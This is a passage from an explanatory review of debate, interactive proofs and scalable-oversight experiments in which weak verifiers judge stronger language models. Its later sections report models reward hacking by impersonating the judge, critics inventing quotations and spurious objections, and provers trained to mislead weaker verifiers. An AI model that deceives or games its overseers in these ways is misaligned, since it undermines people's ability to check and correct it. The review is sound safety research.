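*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) recovers part of what is lost when there is only one prover. One method works for robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change, so the verifier can make spot checks. If changing 1% of the answers never changes the result, one version of this method needs on the order of 100 judgements, however long the computation is, but it is secure only against provers limited to polynomial time. The search for a single bug is not robust, because changing one answer about one part of the program can reverse the verdict.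 Another method requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial.

### When an honest prover cannot find the argument

A prover may know the right answer and still be unable to defend it. The general game requires only that the prover could give the right verdict by itself. In nip, a prover that cannot find a proof raises the completeness error. This failure is more dangerous in debate, because the judge relies on the honest debater to expose lies.

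Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with the example of a product of two huge primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges and asserts that each range contains none. Both debaters know that one of these assertions is false, but the honest one cannot tell which to challenge.

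Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids this by having one debater write out every step of the argument. The other debater points to a step it disputes, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of *t* steps, the honest debater needs on the order of *t* log *t* steps to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the computation.

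A second version allows for questions on which people disagree. A model reviewing studies of caffeine and learning might say that 75% of people would find a certain study flawed. If its opponent disputes this, human raters judge that one study, and the model wins if the share who find it flawed is close enough to 75%. The drawback of both versions is that the model has to write so much. To defend a program, it would have to explain every part in terms a person could check, even though the judge will read almost none of it.

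In prover-estimator debate, the prover splits its claim into subclaims and the estimator gives each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can answer directly. The prover receives a reward in proportion to the estimator's errors, but only when it correctly identifies the direction of those errors.

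The estimator therefore does not have to find the flaw. If one of ten assertions about factors is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator gives each a one-in-ten chance of being false. Whichever assertion the prover picks, the estimate is probably off by only 0.1, so the prover gains little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average gain in this way, using more computing power than the prover but not vastly more. Their bound grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number must stay small. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it does not show that training will find one.

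An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. The number ρ, unrelated to the margin ρ in Proposition 9, measures how much such changes can grow at each step. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, overturning the majority means overturning a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. If a program works only when all ten of its parts work, ρ is 10. Training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates of *d* rounds each before the rewards become informative. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates for the drug and 100,000 for the program, and the latter is no better than picking one of the ten subclaims at random in each round.

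Instability makes the protocol reject good arguments but does not help a dishonest prover. However, the guarantee holds only on average over questions, so it is weaker than soundness. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the main theorem because an earlier draft defined stability wrongly.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a circuit of about a million logic gates, a judge has to read only 23 bits: twenty to learn which gate is in dispute and three to check it. For anything that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The result assumes all-powerful debaters, so it does not help an honest model that cannot find its argument.

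### Keeping the verifier fixed

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains only the prover. The verifier is a fixed, hand-written algorithm with proven soundness. The prover can learn either by imitating conversations the verifier accepted or by reinforcement learning with the verifier's verdict as the reward.

The trained model is guaranteed to be correct only on average. If it convinces the verifier on 90% of questions and the soundness error is 1%, it must be right on at least 89% of all questions. But a user can also check each answer separately by running the verifier, which is not possible with an average score alone.

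*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that limit false acceptance for every prover strategy from those that limit only an average error over tasks. A hand-written verifier gives the first, stronger kind before any training starts, whereas a nip verifier has it only if training gets close enough to the right equilibrium. But someone has to write the hand-written verifier, and nobody can yet do that for Hammond and Adam-Day's code example. Amit and colleagues tested their method on simple arithmetic. Hammond and Adam-Day hypothesize that proof systems will scale to real AI systems best if the verifier can learn the protocol.

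## How the agents were trained and what the experiments found

### Training towards an equilibrium

A verifier that learns its own protocol must be trained to reach a verifier-led equilibrium, but ordinary training isn't designed to find one. Networks usually learn by gradient descent, in which each network repeatedly adjusts its weights to lower its own loss, as if the other network's weights were fixed. As the leader, the verifier must also account for how the prover will respond to each change in its own weights.

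An invented example shows the difference, using a single number for each strategy. The prover chooses *p* and has the loss (*p* − *v*)²/2, so its best reply is to copy the verifier's number, *v*. The verifier's loss is (*p* − 1)²/2 + *v*²/2. If the verifier treats *p* as fixed, it can lower only the second term, so it moves to *v* = 0. The prover follows to *p* = 0, and the verifier's loss is 1/2. If the verifier accounts for the prover's copying, it chooses *v* = 1/2 and its loss is 1/4.

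Hammond and Adam-Day describe how gradients could lead to the second outcome. The prover learns much faster than the verifier, so it always stays close to its best reply. With Lᵥ and Lₚ as the two losses, the verifier then moves against

∇ᵥLᵥ − ∇ₚLᵥ · (∇²ₚLₚ)⁻¹ · ∇ₚᵥLₚ

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second estimates how a change in the verifier will shift the prover's best reply, and how that shift will affect the verifier's loss. In the example, the expression equals *v* + (*p* − 1), which is zero at *v* = *p* = 1/2. Hammond and Adam-Day cite a 2020 proof that this kind of training very probably ends near an equilibrium, though only a local one, where no small change of strategy helps.

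The correction takes too much computation for large networks because it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the prover. For a billion weights, that matrix has 10¹⁸ entries. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) needs less computation because it replaces the inverse with the prover's learning rate, so the verifier accounts for one step of the prover's learning instead of its full reply. With a learning rate of 0.1, the verifier in the example would stop at about 0.09, with a loss of 0.42. LOLA may also fail to converge, but combining it with a related method restores a guarantee of local convergence.

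The experiments used simpler training methods. In the graph experiments, each agent trained separately with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the code experiments, the agents learned by expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own successful attempts. Neither method makes the verifier a leader or targets the worst input, so the experiments compare the conversation rules but do not test the equilibrium theorems.

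### The graph experiment

Here the claim is that two graphs are isomorphic, the opposite of the claim in the classical protocol. A relabelling that turns one graph into the other would prove it, so adp could handle the task if its single message were long enough, but each message held only a pair of points.

Hammond and Adam-Day generated 10,000 pairs of random graphs with 7 to 11 points, half of them isomorphic, and kept a fifth of the pairs for testing. The agents were graph neural networks, in which each layer passes information between neighbouring points. The prover had five layers and the verifier two.

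This design gives precise control over the gap in ability. A standard procedure, the Weisfeiler-Leman test, labels every point and then repeatedly updates each label using its neighbours' labels. If the two graphs ever have different collections of labels, they are not isomorphic. A two-layer network can do no better than two rounds of this test, and 70% of the non-isomorphic pairs needed more rounds to tell apart. Working alone, the verifier could therefore at best accept every isomorphic pair and reject 30% of the others, for an accuracy of 65%.

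Over ten training runs per protocol, only nip improved on a baseline in which the prover sent random messages. Its verifiers learned to "near-perfectly classify valid instances". If "valid instances" means isomorphic pairs, this describes completeness but not how often a prover could fool the verifiers.

Hammond and Adam-Day attribute nip's success to a simple algorithm. The verifier picks a random point in one graph and asks the prover for a similar point in the other. If the prover can supply one, the graphs are probably isomorphic. Under adp the verifier cannot ask for a point, and the method is harder to learn with two provers.

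Whether this check is sound depends on what "similar" means. If two rounds of labelling cannot separate the graphs, every point in one has a counterpart in the other with the same label, so a lying prover can find a match for any point. The verifier learns more if it marks the two points and compares the graphs again. In the ring of six and the two triangles, for example, all points look alike at first. Marking one point in each graph lets the verifier tell them apart, because the marked point's two neighbours are joined to each other in the triangle but not in the ring. Hammond and Adam-Day do not show which kind of check, if either, their networks learned.

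They also varied the verifier's size. Large verifiers solved the task alone, and the smallest could not solve it at all. The prover helped most at intermediate sizes, where the verifier failed alone but succeeded after learning to query the prover. This is the paper's clearest support for its central idea, although the other protocols showed no such effect. The result also depended on having enough data, since accuracy under nip jumped when the dataset reached 10,000 pairs, the size used in the main experiment.

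In the zk-nip experiment, the leak tended to fall as the researchers raised the prover's penalty for conversations that the simulator could not imitate. The theory requires the prover to put validity strictly first, but the experiment used a weighted sum of validity and zero knowledge. It also measured the average leak, whereas zero knowledge is defined by the largest.

### Checking Python code

The second experiment is much closer to the problem of checking whether a program meets its specification. It uses APPS, a collection of Python problems with human-written solutions and test cases. For each of 4,877 problems, Hammond and Adam-Day took one correct solution and one with a subtle bug inserted by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They told the model to make the code fail on only a small fraction of inputs, and kept the result if it was valid Python and failed at least one test. The median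 edit changed seven characters.

GPT-4o played the provers and the smaller GPT-4o-mini played the verifier. In nip, the prover was told to argue for acceptance whether or not the code was correct. The verifier was told this, and also that half of the solutions contained a bug. On each turn, the verifier could only write one question or a verdict, without writing out any reasoning first.

In each of eight training rounds, the agents held conversations about another tenth of the data. Hammond and Adam-Day then fine-tuned the original models on all the successful conversations so far. They tested the resulting models on problems held out from training.

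Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The gain was largest for nip and mnip, at around 11%, but it is unclear from the text whether this means percentage points or a relative increase.

The nip and mnip protocols did well mainly because they rejected fewer correct programs, which is a gain in completeness. Accepting a faulty program is usually the more dangerous mistake, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* does not report that either protocol made it rarer.

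Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test item ten times and counted the items the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols had far fewer of these than the lone verifier, and mnip had the fewest. The count matters because repeating the run cannot correct these errors, and a single program that the verifier always gets wrong makes the whole system invalid.

A low count doesn't by itself show that a verifier is accurate, because one that tossed a coin would be wrong ten times in a row on only about one program in 1,024. During training, the lone verifier came to judge each program either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, while verdicts reached through conversation stayed more varied. Part of mnip's lead on this measure may therefore come from the randomness of the conversations.

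The published conversations also don't show the verifier using mnip's theoretical advantage, the ability to check one prover's answers against the other's. In both of the paper's mnip examples, the verifier never asks both provers the same question. Two examples are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to attribute the result to cross-examination.

### Debate's bias and the stabilised training

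Debate did worse than nip and mnip largely because its verifier rejected too many programs. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that the debater arguing for rejection has an easier job because it only has to point to one bug, while its opponent has to defend every line. The verifier working alone also tended to reject programs, even after Hammond and Adam-Day tried many versions of its prompt.

Expert iteration made this worse because it keeps only conversations that end in a correct verdict. A verifier that accepts a fifth of programs at random produces four correct rejections for every correct acceptance, so it learns mostly from rejections.

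"Stabilised" expert iteration corrects for this. In the first round, 80% of the verifier's training conversations stay in the data whatever their outcome, with the true label replacing the verifier's verdict. This share falls steadily to zero by the end of training. The change greatly reduced the drift towards rejection and lowered the share of always-wrong items under every protocol, and debate did particularly well.

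It also made the lone verifier much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed only a little, rising for some and falling for others. The original gain from interaction must therefore shrink by most of the lone verifier's improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day show the new accuracies in a chart but give no figure for the remaining gap. The 11% is best read as an advantage over a lone verifier whose accuracy the training method had limited.

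Even before any fine-tuning, and so regardless of training method, the verifier was more accurate when it could question a prover than when it worked alone, at all three levels of difficulty. This gain might not mean that the prover's answers were informative. The verifier tended to reject programs, but half of them were correct, so a prover that always argued for acceptance could raise accuracy just by making the verifier accept more often.

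The tests also used the provers that had trained with the verifier. Anil et al. and Kirchner et al. went further by training new provers to attack a finished verifier, which is a closer test of soundness.

### Training debaters against a weaker judge

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's models, so later experiments are a better guide to what such protocols can do now. Nobody appears to have published a replication of these experiments, and Hammond and Adam-Day do not appear to have published a follow-up. Most of the newer work is about debate.

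When the paper first came out, few careful studies had used language models to compare protocols. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), led by Zachary Kenton, covered several kinds of task but did not train the debaters. As Hammond and Adam-Day summarise it, debate helped a weak judge more than "consultancy", in which a single model argues its case, but the judge did little better with debate than alone. Kenton's team thought the lack of training might be one reason. Arnesen, Rein and Michael did train the debaters, on questions about a text, and the judge became more accurate. Giving consultants equivalent training did not help.

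In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) applied much stronger training pressure. A model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style maths problems, and the smaller Flash Lite judged the answers. In the baseline, the solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour. In debate, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining share. The judge stayed fixed throughout, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

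Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the solver stayed accurate for many more training steps.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
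| True answers as reward | 77.3% |

The two-point difference in the peaks is small. The stability matters more, because without true answers nobody would know when to stop training the baseline.

However, the critic did not become honest. In early trials with no word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think players will exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Adding a rebuttal round made the judge more reliable, although the solver responded with accusations and text in capital letters.

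They also tried rewarding the critic for persuading the judge of the true verdict. The critic learned this slowly, even though it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones in a separate test. The same difficulty would raise the completeness error in an interactive proof.

According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues also raised accuracy, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells's experiment used easier problems, which the starting model had already nearly mastered. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) generated several attempts and kept the best instead of training the model, which takes more compute. Choosing from ten attempts raised accuracy by 20–40% and was already enough to cause some exploitation of the judge.

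The judge in Kenton's experiment stayed fixed, whereas a neural interactive proof also trains the verifier, so the results do not show whether a learning verifier would have caught the tricks. They do suggest that eight rounds of expert iteration may have been too mild a test, because provers trained harder might have found weaknesses that Hammond and Adam-Day's provers did not find.

### When a conversation helps

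In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested untrained models on programming problems and logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The table gives the change in the judge's score compared with consultancy, in percentage points. The score averages performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot do well by always giving the same verdict.

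| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the two changes near zero could be due to chance. Where debate helped, the judge accepted a smaller share of the wrong answers, by 7 to 10 points, and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. The code experiment did not clearly show this kind of improvement.

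Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic could classify answers better than the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In their May paper, the judge's raw ability did not predict the outcome. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post rewritten in June with an added maths test, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) instead say that the judge must be above a capability threshold. There were too few pairings of critic and judge to settle which description is better.

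Two further results raise doubts about nip, whose theoretical power comes from repeated questions. A single critique gave the judge almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In a preliminary test, letting the judge ask questions did not significantly change its accuracy either. However, these judges had not been trained in what to ask, which the verifier in a neural interactive proof is supposed to learn.

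Models may also be poor substitutes for human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate led humans to correct their judgments but did not have this effect on weaker models. If this finding holds more widely, experiments with small models as judges could underestimate how much debate would help people.

In 2025, Engels and colleagues compared oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code, and rated each side's ability with Elo scores, as in chess. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate did best at a given gap in ability between the two sides, but the success rate fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

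### Provers and verifiers that improve together

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a larger-scale example of a learning verifier, in a model that both writes and checks mathematical proofs. Training alternates between the two skills. As the verifier improves, it gives the proof writer better feedback, and the resulting proofs give the verifier harder cases. A second check tests whether the faults the verifier reports are real, which largely stops it from inventing them. With more computing time for checking, the system can also label difficult proofs without human help.

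This shows that alternating training can work on a demanding task. But training rewards the proof writer for finding and fixing its own errors, not for misleading the verifier, and the same model writes and checks the proofs. The method therefore provides little evidence about a weak verifier facing a stronger, dishonest prover.

*Trust but Verify* (2026) keeps the prover and verifier roles separate but uses existing models without training them. The exchange between the models determines whether the system reports an answer or abstains. The paper names *Neural Interactive Proofs* as its closest relative and states that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs do not carry over.

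### The limits that Hammond and Adam-Day state

Hammond and Adam-Day caution that their methods are "far from being ready to enforce safety" in complex applications and should not count as a guarantee. They tested only two kinds of task and left out several variants, such as debates in which both sides speak at once or the provers choose which answer to defend. In their 2025 conference slides, they wrote that training algorithms still needed much improvement, and listed new algorithms, tasks and protocols and the effects of scale as their next steps.

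Their ethics statement also warns that training in these games partly consists of teaching a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, a skill that could later work on people. In the code experiment, the prover's instructions were to keep persuading the verifier "no matter what". The invented quotations in Kenton and colleagues' debates show that models can also learn such tactics from the reward alone, since the critic's standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions.
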